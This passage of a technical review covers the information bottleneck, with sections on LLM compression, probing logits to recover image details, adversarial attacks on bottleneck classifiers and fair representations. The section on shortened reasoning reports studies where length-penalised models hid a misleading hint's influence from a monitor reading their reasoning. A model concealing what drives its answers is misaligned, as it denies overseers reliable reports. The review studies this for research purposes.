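A low total amount of information about the input is better evidence that a layer has discarded nuisance information than a fall in that total during training. One of Nothnagel and Geiger's binary networks classified MNIST digits with 96.8% accuracy, and its last hidden layer ended with only slightly more than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of information about the input. The layer mostly produced ten binary patterns, one per digit. Fano's inequality, which limits how much information can be missing at a given error rate, implies that the layer had at least 3.0 bits about the digit, leaving little more than 0.3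 bits for everything else. By the same proof that gave the nuisance bound, no decoder can extract more than this from the layer about any property that is independent of the digit. Ordinary training therefore removed nearly all nuisance information from one layer without a compression penalty, though the layer had only ten binary neurons and earlier layers may have kept far more.

Like the nuisance bound, this guarantee does not cover properties that correlate with the label. The experiments on training phases did not test whether a network would discard a cue that improves its predictions.

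## Whether large language models discard what a task does not need

Large language models learn mainly through pre-training, in which they predict what comes next in a huge collection of text. Pre-training includes no compression penalty, so large models, like the small networks in the phase dispute, would have to discard irrelevant detail on their own. Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether they do. One concludes that pre-training compresses text almost as well as theory allows. The other recovers most of the content of a picture from inside models that only had to answer yes or no about it. The studies disagree mostly because they define the task differently and measure at different levels of detail.

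### Estimating information in a model with billions of parameters

*Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) studies OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers published snapshots from throughout pre-training. It compares versions with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The largest version has 64 layers, and each vector has 5,120 numbers. At this size, sorting each number into bins, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did, would take far too much memory.

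Conklin and colleagues instead used the soft-entropy estimator, an existing method that records only a vector's approximate direction. They applied it to each layer as follows.

1. Scale every vector to length one, so that it becomes a point on a sphere.
2. Place 100 reference points at random on the same sphere.
3. Take the cosine of the angle between the vector and each reference point, and turn the 100 cosines into weights that add up to one. The nearest points get most of the weight.
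4. Average these weights over all tokens in the sample. The entropy of the average, divided by log 100, is H(Z), which lies between zero and one.
5. Repeat the fourth step using only the tokens that share a label x, which gives H(Z|X=x). The average of this over all labels is H(Z|X), and I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

They then averaged the results over all layers. If each word's vectors point in a direction distinct to that word, knowing the word narrows down the direction a lot, and the estimate is high.

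The model's real input at any position is all of the text so far, but a long passage almost never occurs twice, so labelling each vector with its full input would leave no groups to average. Conklin and colleagues therefore let X be the current token alone, or the current token plus the one, two or three before it (a bigram, trigram or quadgram). Y is the same number of tokens from the text that follows. It can extend beyond the next token because training also adjusts how the model computes the current vector in response to errors in later predictions.

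Their main measure, which they call optimality, is the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z). A ratio of one means that the vectors carry as much information about the following text as about the preceding text.

### The path through pre-training

On 10,000 samples from C4, a broad crawl of the web, the 7-billion-parameter model went through two phases. First, information about the following text rose. Then, as the model's predictions began to improve more slowly, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held steady, so the ratio rose. This second phase took up most of pre-training. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the pattern also appeared on two other text collections and with 50 reference points instead of 100.

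The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from a ratio of one. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model must be large enough relative to the complexity of its data to compress well. But size does not fully explain the results, because in Pythia, an older family trained on about 7% as much text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training.

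With trigram and quadgram labels, information about the following text also fell in the second phase. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the text before and after any given point, which makes it hard to compress one without the other. But the model's prediction loss was still falling, which, by the same bound that VIB uses, raises the minimum amount of information the last layer must contain about the next token. The measured decline may therefore come more from the coarse estimator and the averaging over layers than from any real drop in predictive information.

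They also checked how this information correlated with scores on six benchmarks, using 47 finished models from six families. Models with less information about the current token tended to score better (a rank correlation of −0.38). A higher ratio of next-token to current-token information was more strongly correlated with better scores (0.52), but next-token information had no significant correlation on its own (0.08).

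The strongest correlation, 0.76, is for a different quantity: how much information the vectors contain about whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. This correlation concerns one named label and is not evidence that compression improves performance. The preference data also tend to favour correct and relevant answers, so a model that separates good answers from bad ones would probably do well on both measures. In the Llama family, training after pre-training consistently increased preference information but barely changed information about the input.

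### What the estimate can miss

Conklin and colleagues describe models with a ratio near one as optimally compressed, but acknowledge that this relies on a simplified bound. The true optimum often requires more than one bit about the input for each bit about the target, as in the two-cue example. They tried to compute the true bound for language, but the calculation began to fail for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

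Short labels weaken the bound further. I(Y;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Z) when X is everything the model has read. But when X is only the current token, a vector can contain information about the next token that came from much earlier in the passage. The ratio of I(Y;Z) to I(X;Z) could then exceed one even if both are measured correctly, and the vector could still contain superfluous information when the ratio is near one.

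Because the labels are short, I(X;Z) could also have fallen for another reason. A model might learn to give the word "bank" different vectors in passages about rivers and passages about money. The vectors for "bank" would then spread out, so knowing the word would narrow down the direction less and the estimate would fall, even though the vectors held more information about the passage. This fits the study's finding that the 1-billion-parameter model had more information about single tokens and less about their context than the larger models did. The samples were up to 512 tokens long, but even the widest labels covered only four tokens, so a vector could gain much information about the wider passage while the measured information fell.

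The estimator's resolution matters even more for hidden attributes. With 100 reference points, it can register at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, per layer. Among the finished models, the highest value for information about the current token was 0.15 on the scale from zero to one. That is about one bit, enough to sort words into two equal groups but far too little to identify a word. Sampling error aside, the estimate is a lower limit on the true information, since the weights depend only on the vector and lose most of its detail. Conklin and colleagues claim only to compare models and snapshots on the same sample, not to measure the true entropy.

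A rough calculation from their formulas shows how much an estimator like this can miss. Suppose a yes-or-no attribute, equally likely to be true or false, moves the vector by a tenth of its length in a direction that nothing else affects. A linear probe would read the attribute perfectly, so the vector contains a full bit of information about it. But such a small shift changes each cosine only slightly, and the 100 weights would contain less than 0.02 bits about the attribute. The model could learn or forget the attribute during training without visibly changing the curve. Averaging over layers hides even more, because the average can fall while one layer keeps the attribute intact.

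### Reading a picture from a one-word answer

Fedzechkina and colleagues instead named specific attributes and trained a probe for each. The task, as in the first section, was to determine whether a picture contained a certain object. They probed the inside of the model as well as its logits to find where the unneeded information disappears.

The models in both studies are transformers, a type of network in which each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the stream, so information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The values of the stream after each layer are called hidden states. For each token in its vocabulary, the model computes a weighted sum of the final vector's entries, with different weights for each token. These sums are the logits.

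The "logit lens" applies that last step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens first corrects the hidden state with a linear transformation trained for that layer, because earlier layers use a slightly different format from the last one. Fedzechkina and colleagues recorded the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, a trajectory of about 70 numbers per question.

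The researchers tested three models that handle pictures and text, Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. One set of images consisted of 2,400 computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects. They also made copies with added noise or blur, which often changed the models' answer from "yes" to "no". Noise strength therefore affects the answer. The object's material usually doesn't affect it unless the question mentions material, and the number of other objects usually doesn't either. All results below are from linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B.

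| What the probe reads | Noise strength (error; baseline 1.00) | Target's colour (accuracy; chance 12%) | Target's material (accuracy; chance 50%) | Number of other objects (average error; baseline 2.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden state | 0.01 | 85% | 84% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for yes and no | 0.03 | 62% | 69% | 1.13 |
| Top two logits | 0.78 | 14% | 50% | 1.78 |
| All variants of yes and no (10–13 logits) | 0.10 | 36% | 57% | 1.67 |
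| Top 70 or so logits | 0.05 | 85% | 71% | 1.27 |
| Top 540 or so logits | 0.02 | 85% | 82% | 0.84 |

The hidden states retained nearly everything the researchers looked for about the target and much of the background. Probes that predicted which colours, shapes, materials and sizes appeared among the other objects were right 65% to 87% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The top two logits revealed little except the noise, and that only weakly. Fedzechkina and colleagues say the noise can be read from these logits with high accuracy, but the probe's error was 0.78, not far below the baseline of 1.00. One likely reason is that the probe's data included questions about absent objects, so a low score for "yes" could mean either a noisy picture or a missing object.

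More logits reveal more because each one is a different weighted sum of the entries of the same final vector. With enough independent sums, an observer could solve for that vector up to a final rescaling, so the full list of logits contains about as much information as the last hidden state. The table also shows that the top 70 or so logits reveal about as much about the target as the tuned-lens trajectory, which has the same number of values but requires access to the model's internals.

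The second set of images, ordinary photographs, better shows what this could mean for privacy. The researchers asked the model about some other object and trained a probe to tell whether a person was in the picture. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe was right 94% of the time using the best hidden state, 50% (chance) using the top two logits, 73% using about the top 70 and 92% using about the top 470.

Many commercial services show at most 20 logits per answer. When the researchers simulated that limit, the best accuracy on the person task was a weak 58% to 62% across the three models. The limit gave less protection elsewhere, and probes on Qwen3-VL-8B still identified the target's colour 48% of the time, four times the chance rate. On two attributes of the computer-generated scenes, an attacker would need about 100 example queries to beat chance, and accuracy levelled off after about 5,000. These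 results show what a probe can read, but not whether the models use that information.

### Compressed for which task?

Conklin's team measured information relevant to the text that follows, averaged over a web crawl. Almost every detail of a picture or passage is relevant to that target, because some continuation could mention it. Few of those details are relevant to a yes-or-no question, so a representation could be perfectly compressed for the first task and still hold far more than the second one needs. Fedzechkina and colleagues similarly observe that the information bottleneck defines an optimum for one target, while a general-purpose model has to serve targets that nobody knows in advance.

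Suppose a picture contains ten independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and a user will ask about one of them at random. A model that forms its representation before it sees the question must keep all ten bits to be sure of the answer. Each fact it keeps adds one bit to the representation and provides, on average, a tenth of a bit about the answer. The model therefore keeps all ten facts if β is below 0.1, but if β is above 0.1 it discards all ten, including the one the user will ask about. If one of the facts is the sex of the person in the picture, the penalty applies to it in the same way as to the other nine. A fact is more likely to survive compression the more often questions depend on it, and people ask about sensitive attributes too.

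This explains why a general model keeps so much information overall, but it does not fully explain these probe results. The researchers probed the model after it had read the question, at the position where it was about to answer. The model did not need to copy irrelevant details to that position, because later tokens could still retrieve them from the positions where it had processed the picture, but it copied many of them anyway. Pre-training does little to discourage this, because the loss does not penalise extra information and the residual stream preserves whatever later layers do not change. The model did favour the attributes mentioned in the question, which probes on the logits recovered more accurately than the others.

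The studies also used different models and measures. Conklin's team tracked changes during training at a coarse resolution, while Fedzechkina's team probed finished models for one attribute at a time. The coarse measure can fall while probes still recover an attribute with near-perfect accuracy. Neither study gives developers reason to expect that a large language model will have dropped a sensitive attribute because the current task does not need it.

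### When the written reasoning gets shorter

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often reward them for keeping it short, because each token takes computing time. This reward acts as a kind of compression penalty, but only on the visible text. Information left out of the text can still affect the answer through the hidden states.

A length penalty sometimes removes information that the model needs. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) applied one to Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on grade-school maths problems. The average response shrank from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy would probably have fallen less if the model had still been doing the missing steps without writing them down.

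Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found cases where information seems to have moved out of the written reasoning instead of being discarded. They trained three models on maths problems, using three kinds of pressure to shorten their reasoning, then gave them medical questions containing a misleading sentence, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. A monitor model read only the reasoning and judged whether the sentence had influenced the answer. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less on a detection score that runs from zero to one, but under the tightest length limit the score for Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. When Qwen3-8B chose the suggested option, the monitor judged that the reasoning ignored the misleading sentence 40% of the time, up from 6% before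 training. In one case, a model followed a false suggestion about a diagnosis both before and after training, but gave it as a reason only before.

Shortening a model's reasoning does not always hide what influenced its answer. When the same models adjusted their advice to suit a user's political or personal views, the monitor detected this about as well as before, even in reasoning up to 70% shorter, possibly because mentioning such an influence takes only a sentence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested how well the reasoning helped an observer predict a model's answers to related questions. Shorter reasoning was less helpful in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models' answers had become less consistent, which no explanation could make up for.

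Feron and a co-author (2026), in *side effects of length penalty in rl*, even found an improvement after training two small models with a length penalty. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. When a hint changed the answer, the trained models were more likely to write that they had relied on it. This result depends on how reliance on the hint is counted. The researchers counted only reasoning that presented the hint as grounds for the answer, while earlier work on other models counted any mention of the hint and found a decrease. Even before the training, shorter responses tended to acknowledge the hint more often, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for less than half of the increase under the strongest penalty. They have no explanation for the rest.

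## Adversarial robustness: bottleneck classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Adversarial examples are a more direct test of what a model acts on than the probes used on language models. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it, often too slightly for a person to notice. If a bottleneck removes irrelevant detail, such alterations should have little effect. Early tests on image classifiers seemed to confirm this, but stronger attacks eliminated most of the bottleneck's advantage.

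### Why noise might help

Alemi and colleagues gave an intuitive reason to expect VIB to resist adversarial examples. The encoder maps each image to a distribution of codes instead of a single code, so a small, idiosyncratic change to the image should be less likely to affect the classifier's output.

Suppose one coordinate of the representation separates two classes, with a mean of −2 for one class, a mean of +2 for the other, and a standard deviation of one. A decoder that classifies by sign is wrong 2.3% of the time. If an alteration moves the mean 0.1 towards the other class, the error rate rises only to 2.9%. The attacker has to move the mean by more than two to make the wrong answer more likely than the right one. The compression penalty should also help, because it discourages the encoder from responding to details that do not improve its predictions.

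This reasoning assumes that a small change in the image causes only a small change in the mean. The nuisance bound does not guarantee this, because an attacker's alterations do not occur in the training data and are not independent of the label. The attacker chooses each one to push the model away from the correct answer.

### How the attacks work

The attackers in most of these experiments know the model's weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss L, and the attacker changes the pixels to increase it. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign attack (FGS), takes a single step:

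x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker increases the loss. The attack shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With pixel values between 0 and 1, researchers usually set ε to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, about 3% of the range. On MNIST they allow much larger changes.

The gradient describes the loss only very close to the original image, so one large step can fail to find a misclassified image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, PGD moves it back to the limit. PGD normally starts at a random point within the permitted range. A restart repeats the search from another random point, and the attacker needs only one search to succeed.

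Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under attack. An attack can miss alterations that would fool the model, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one. That limit can be far too high if the defence causes gradient obfuscation, meaning that the gradient points the attacker in useless directions. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists three forms: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. A bottleneck's noise can make gradients random, and a very confident classifier can make them vanish because its loss is close to zero all around the image.

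### The reported gains

Alemi and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 MNIST test images with FGS and with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses an optimiser to search for the smallest successful change. The second attack made an ordinary network misclassify every image, while VIB networks did significantly better over a broad range of β. Under FGS, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to about 5% at ε = 0.35 and 1% at ε = 0.5, and the VIB networks again did better.

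VIB networks were surprisingly robust to the Carlini–Wagner attack even when β was almost zero and there was almost no pressure to compress. This did not fit the explanation that compression made the networks robust. Alemi and colleagues attributed the result to the form of the encoder and decoder, which together behave roughly like a quadratic classifier.

They also tried ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their VIB network, which worked on features from an existing image model, kept only about 45 bits per photograph. It classified 80.1% of unaltered photographs correctly, against 78.8% for a similar network without the bottleneck. The attacker tried to make each network label 30 photographs as soccer balls. This worked on all 30 with the ordinary network but on only 17 with the VIB network, where the changes had to be nearly seven times as large on average.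 However, the VIB network still misclassified the other 13 altered photographs as something else.

Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, reported more striking gains with the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), which penalises only the superfluous information, I(X;Z|Y). The network adds Gaussian noise to its last hidden layer during training but not at test time. The penalty pulls each code towards a learned average for its class. Its weight is e^(−ρ), so a lower ρ means stronger compression.

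They trained 25 CEB networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of ρ and attacked the successful ones with 20 steps of PGD. They compared these with an ordinary network and one that Madry and colleagues had protected by adversarial training. In adversarial training, the network learns to correctly classify images that an attacker alters during training.

The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.9% to 95.1% for the CEB networks, which were about as accurate as the ordinary network. When an attack changed each pixel by up to 8/255, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 8%. Many of the CEB networks were more accurate under this attack than the adversarially trained network, which had trained against attacks of the same kind. When the attack instead limited the total Euclidean size of the change, CEB networks scored over 80%, the ordinary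 network 66% and the adversarially trained one 45.7%. On ImageNet, CEB raised a large network's accuracy under a 20-step attack from 0.09% to 17.09%, but it barely helped smaller networks.

In *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020), Fischer also tested transfer attacks, in which the attacker designs alterations against one model and tries them on another. A CEB network with 97.5% accuracy on unaltered images resisted transfer attacks even better than direct ones. This is some evidence against gradient obfuscation, since a transfer attack does not use the target's gradients. But alterations designed for one model often fail on another because the models differ.

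The CIFAR-10 gains in Fischer and Alemi's study also depended on removing batch normalisation, a routine step that rescales a layer's activations and has little to do with the bottleneck. CEB networks that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the per-pixel attack.

### Restarts and stronger attacks

Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) retested both methods in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. They followed the original MNIST set-up, trained ten VIB networks for each value of β, and reproduced the large gains under FGS.

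The gains at ε = 0.5 overstated the networks' robustness. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image the same grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on ten digits. Some VIB networks stayed above 10%, so FGS must have missed alterations that were certain to work.

Korshunova and colleagues then used 40-step PGD to attack the networks trained with β = 0.01, the value that had performed best under FGS. At ε = 0.2, adding restarts reduced accuracy to zero. Even at ε = 0.1, VIB networks could be less robust than the ordinary network when the attack used enough restarts.

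The first CIFAR-10 evaluation used 20 steps of PGD from a single starting point. Some undefended networks scored above the 45.8% reported for Madry's adversarially trained network. Because undefended networks are extremely fragile, this suggested that the attack was weak. Additional restarts again reduced the scores considerably.

The strongest test ran three attacks in sequence, with five or ten restarts each and 100 or 200 steps per restart. Two of the attacks replaced the usual loss with one based on differences between the class scores, which can still provide a useful gradient when the classifier is very confident. All the networks tested were more than 90% accurate on unaltered images, but the ordinary networks fell to 0% under attack. The accuracy of the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) networks under attack varied widely with their random starting weights, and the best one reached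 15.8%.

Plots of the loss around individual images showed why simple attacks had struggled. The best CEB network's loss was flat in places and far from smooth, unlike that of a typical adversarially trained network. The plots also suggested that CEB networks might withstand changes much smaller than 8/255.

Korshunova and colleagues considered it an open question whether bottlenecks offer any advantage over an ordinary network. Their MNIST results suggest that VIB does not. On CIFAR-10, some CEB networks kept an advantage under the strongest attack, but the results varied so much with the starting weights that the defence is hard to rely on. Part of that variation may reflect failures of the attack, and even the best score is only an upper limit on the network's robustness.

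### When one bit is enough

The re-test included an artificial problem in which compression should select the robust feature. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The feature x₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 when Y is +1 and between −10 and 0 when Y is −1, so its sign always gives the label. The feature x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. An attacker who can shift a feature by one can reverse the sign of any x₂ value, but of only 10% of x₁ values.

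The sign of x₁ takes one bit, and x₂ adds nothing to it. This makes x₂ redundant in the first section's sense, so an ideal bottleneck would drop it at any β between zero and one. Korshunova and colleagues found that a simple VIB classifier used x₂ anyway, and that shifting x₂ by one made the classifier mislabel many inputs.

They did not identify the cause, but suggested it could be the training method or the approximations in VIB's loss. Another plausible reason is that the encoder's output changes gradually with x₁. When x₁ is close to zero, the noise hides the sign of x₁, so x₂ does add information.

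Korshunova and colleagues also tested VIB on an existing example problem with one robust feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and 100 fragile ones. Each fragile feature is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.3 in the direction of the label, so an attacker can make it indicate the opposite label by shifting it by 0.6. VIB was more robust than an ordinary linear classifier, but only when it sampled noise at test time. Korshunova and colleagues thought the compression penalty might make VIB rely on the robust feature.

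Little in the objective would make an ideal bottleneck do that. The sum of the fragile features has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Recording that sign takes one bit and provides 0.985 bits of information about the label. Recording the robust feature also takes one bit but provides only 0.714 bits. As with the forbidden cue in the first section, the objective has no term for the property that matters, which here is how easily an attacker can change a feature.

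### An average over the data

The VIB loss depends only on the codes that the encoder assigns to the training images. On the coordinate with means of −2 and +2, two encoders could assign the same codes to these images, and so have the same classification loss and KL penalty, but treat nearby images differently. One could change its output gradually between the two classes, while the other switches abruptly from −2 to +2 a tiny distance from each image of the first class. An imperceptible change to the first-class images would then raise the second encoder's error rate on them from 2.3% to 97.7%.

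More data or a better estimate of I(X;Z) would not solve this, because mutual information is an average over inputs that occur naturally, and an attacker's images almost never do. Stronger compression does not help either, since the smallest sufficient representation of a two-class problem is a single bit, and the attacker only has to flip that bit.

Adversarial training addresses the problem directly by choosing the weights θ that minimise

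E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where the maximum is over all alterations δ that change no pixel by more than ε. The expectation is still an average over images, but for each image it counts the worst result nearby. The IB objective has no such maximum. Korshunova and colleagues made the same point about their classifiers, which were free to place the boundaries between classes very close to the data. They also cited a similar diagnosis by Cemgil and colleagues for the β-VAE, a related model that generates images. There, increasing β did not produce robust representations unless training also forced the encoder to be smooth.

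### Bottlenecks with additional protection

Later work has mostly combined the bottleneck with adversarial training or another penalty. Researchers now usually test such defences with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. One of the four uses no gradients, so gradient obfuscation is unlikely to inflate the result, according to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025). *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes further checks, including whether more steps make the attack stronger and whether attackers with full access to the model do better than those without it.

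Some proposed improvements have not been tested with attacks this strong. Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, replaced VIB's noise with a second network that estimates I(X;Z) while the encoder is trained to reduce it. Under FGS on MNIST at ε = 0.1, their network scored 72%, compared with 16% for VIB and 36% for dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. They also used DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, and a targeted version of FGS, but not PGD with restarts or AutoAttack. Since VIB's gains under FGS had been misleading, these results provide little evidence about robustness to a determined attacker.

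Qian, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, did use PGD, and their MNIST results independently support the re-test. With ε = 0.1 for both attacks, VIB scored 97% under FGS and 43% under 40 steps of PGD, while an ordinary network scored 91% and 87%.

Qian and colleagues then trained VIB to match the outputs of a reference network that had seen only unaltered images, and added adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, this version scored 76% under PGD, compared with 67% for an adversarially trained network without a bottleneck. But the attack was probably too weak for a fair comparison. An undefended network still scored 46% under it, whereas the undefended networks of Korshunova and colleagues fell to zero under stronger attacks with almost the same ε. Qian and colleagues did not use AutoAttack.

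*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) makes the best case for a bottleneck without adversarial training. Its method, CausalIB, adds noise to the features and penalises differences in how strongly the output responds to different samples of that noise. Unlike VIB's loss, this penalty addresses how the output behaves near each code. On MNIST under a 20-step PGD attack, a network with only the new penalty scored 17%, one with only the compression penalty 39%, and one with both 54%, so compression seemed to help.

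Across three network designs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 29% to 35% for CausalIB, 19% to 27% for plain VIB, and 0% for undefended networks. Hua and colleagues ran several checks for obfuscation and found that multi-step attacks were stronger than one-step attacks and that, on MNIST, accuracy fell to chance or below as ε grew very large.

In another check by Hua and colleagues, attackers without access to the model's gradients reduced CausalIB's accuracy to 36.0%, almost the same as attackers with full access (35.9%). Against plain VIB, the one-step attack reduced accuracy slightly further without access (39.4%) than with it (41.9%). These results are less reassuring, because the models' gradients may be less useful to attackers than they should be. They did not report a test with many restarts, which had reduced VIB's accuracy to zero on MNIST.

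Adding a bottleneck to an adversarially trained network has made little difference under AutoAttack. *Singular Regularization with Information Bottleneck Improves Model's Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) added a module that adjusts the image and feeds the result into the network's layers. For a large CIFAR-10 network, the standard module raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.92% to 50.94%, and the largest version reached 51.53%. Attacks designed against the module itself did no better than ordinary PGD.

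Even this small gain probably does not come from compression. Li and colleagues assume that sigmoid, an S-shaped function like tanh, compresses its input, so they do not penalise I(X;Z). As the dispute over training phases showed, such a function can push values close together without removing any information. Their training loss also rewards the module for making an attacked image resemble the original, which could improve robustness by itself.

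Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, extended information bottleneck distillation, in which a smaller network trains on attacked images and learns to imitate the outputs and internal features of an adversarially trained teacher. The method uses the difference between the two networks' features as its compression term, although matching a teacher's features does not directly limit what the features reveal about the input. Adding a second teacher, trained only on unaltered images, raised accuracy on such images from 83.3% to 84.0% and left accuracy under AutoAttack at about 52%. Takahashi and colleagues cite earlier findings that the robustness of such methods comes from adversarial training and that distillation only transfers it.

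The table compares results on CIFAR-10 when attacks can change each pixel by up to 8/255. The studies used different network designs, and Korshunova and colleagues used their own combination of attacks, so small differences between studies mean little.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under strong attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 90% | 0% | Korshunova and colleagues |
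| CEB, best network | above 90% | 15.8% | Korshunova and colleagues |
| VIB, three designs | 92–93% | 19–27% | Hua and colleagues |
| CausalIB, three designs | 92–93% | 29–35% | Hua and colleagues |
| Adversarial training | 86.8% | 50.9% | Li and colleagues |
| Adversarial training with the largest added module | 86.9% | 51.5% | Li and colleagues |
| Adversarial training with distillation from two teachers | 84.0% | 51.9% | Takahashi and colleagues |

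A bottleneck alone preserves more accuracy on unaltered images than adversarial training does, and it may provide some real robustness on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training provides much more robustness, and there is no good evidence that adding compression to it helps much.

Researchers continue to propose bottlenecks as defences. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) applies one to classifiers that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. The bottleneck replaces each of the classifier's internal codes with an entry from a fixed list. Small changes to a code usually leave the chosen entry the same, so this step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A fair test of such a defence needs an attack that either substitutes a smooth approximation for this step when calculating gradients or uses no gradients.

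## Sensitive attributes: fair and private representations

Sensitive attributes cause problems even when nobody has tampered with the input. Fairness researchers mainly try to keep attributes such as sex from influencing a model's decisions, while privacy researchers mainly try to keep other people from inferring them from its representations. Both groups have tried to limit I(Z;S), the information that the representation Z contains about a sensitive attribute S.

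### A floor that compression cannot lower

A representation that determines the label Y reveals at least as much about S as the label does:

I(Z;S) ≥ I(Y;S).

Suppose S and Y are fair coins that match 80% of the time. Y then carries 1 − h(0.2) ≈ 0.278 bits of information about S. Every representation that determines Y leaks at least this much, however strong the compression, and an observer can use it to guess S with at least 80% accuracy.

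Going lower means giving up information about the label. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, show that a Z that reveals nothing about S can carry at most H(Y|S) bits about Y, which is 0.722 here. The chain rule extends this to partial leakage:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S) ≤ I(Z;S) + H(Y|S).

Beyond H(Y|S), each further bit about the label costs at least one bit of leakage.

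The loss of accuracy can be large. In the example, the correct answer is "yes" for 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Decisions based on a leak-free Z must have the same acceptance rate in both groups. Whatever the rate, they are wrong for at least 30% of people on average, even if the encoder is given every correct answer.

### What fairness criteria demand of Z

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires a classifier to give positive predictions to every group at the same rate. If the representation Z carries no information about the sensitive attribute S, so that I(Z;S) = 0, every classifier that uses only Z satisfies it. Equalised odds requires equal rates only among people with the same true label Y. Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, write this as I(Z;S|Y) = 0, which means that Z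 can reveal no more about S than Y already does. Equal opportunity, which Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) define in *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck*, requires equal rates only among people whose true label is positive.

A perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity whenever the groups have different shares of positive labels. If the shares differ and the label Y is binary, no representation Z that carries information about Y can satisfy both. Under equalised odds, Z has the same distribution across groups for positive labels, and the same is true for negative labels. The overall distribution of Z in each group is a mixture of these two distributions, weighted by the group's shares of positive and negative labels. It therefore differs between groups unless the two distributions are identical, in which case Z carries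 no information about Y.

Compression can help with equalised odds without any labels for S. Because the network computes Z from X alone,

I(Z;S|Y) ≤ I(X;Z|Y).

The right-hand side is the superfluous information that the conditional entropy bottleneck penalises. If training removes all of it, Z satisfies equalised odds for every attribute. In practice, several bits usually remain, which is enough to encode a person's sex. Equalised odds is also measured against the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. If loan officers used to reject creditworthy women, a model that perfectly reproduces their decisions still satisfies equalised odds.

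### Giving the attribute to the decoder

Deleting S from the input, the obvious way to satisfy demographic parity, often fails because other inputs correlate with S, as Edwards and Storkey pointed out in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015). They pitted the encoder against an adversary trained to predict S from the representation. The adversary's success gives only a lower limit on how much information about S the representation leaks.

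Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, replaced the adversary with an upper bound. They started from an identity that holds whenever the network computes Z from X alone:

I(Z;S) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S).

The leakage is everything Z reveals about the input, minus what it would reveal to someone who already knew S. To reduce it, Moyer and colleagues added a second decoder, which receives both z and s and tries to reconstruct the input x. Training maximises

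E[log q(y|z)] − (β + λ)·KL[p(z|x)‖p(z)] + λ·E[log q(x|z,s)],

where λ is the weight on the leakage. The middle term does the removing, and it is the same kind of compression penalty as in VIB. It pushes out information of every kind, while the last term rewards keeping whatever helps to reconstruct x. Since the second decoder already has s, the encoder loses no reconstruction reward by dropping S from Z. If that decoder received only z, the reward would favour keeping S as well.

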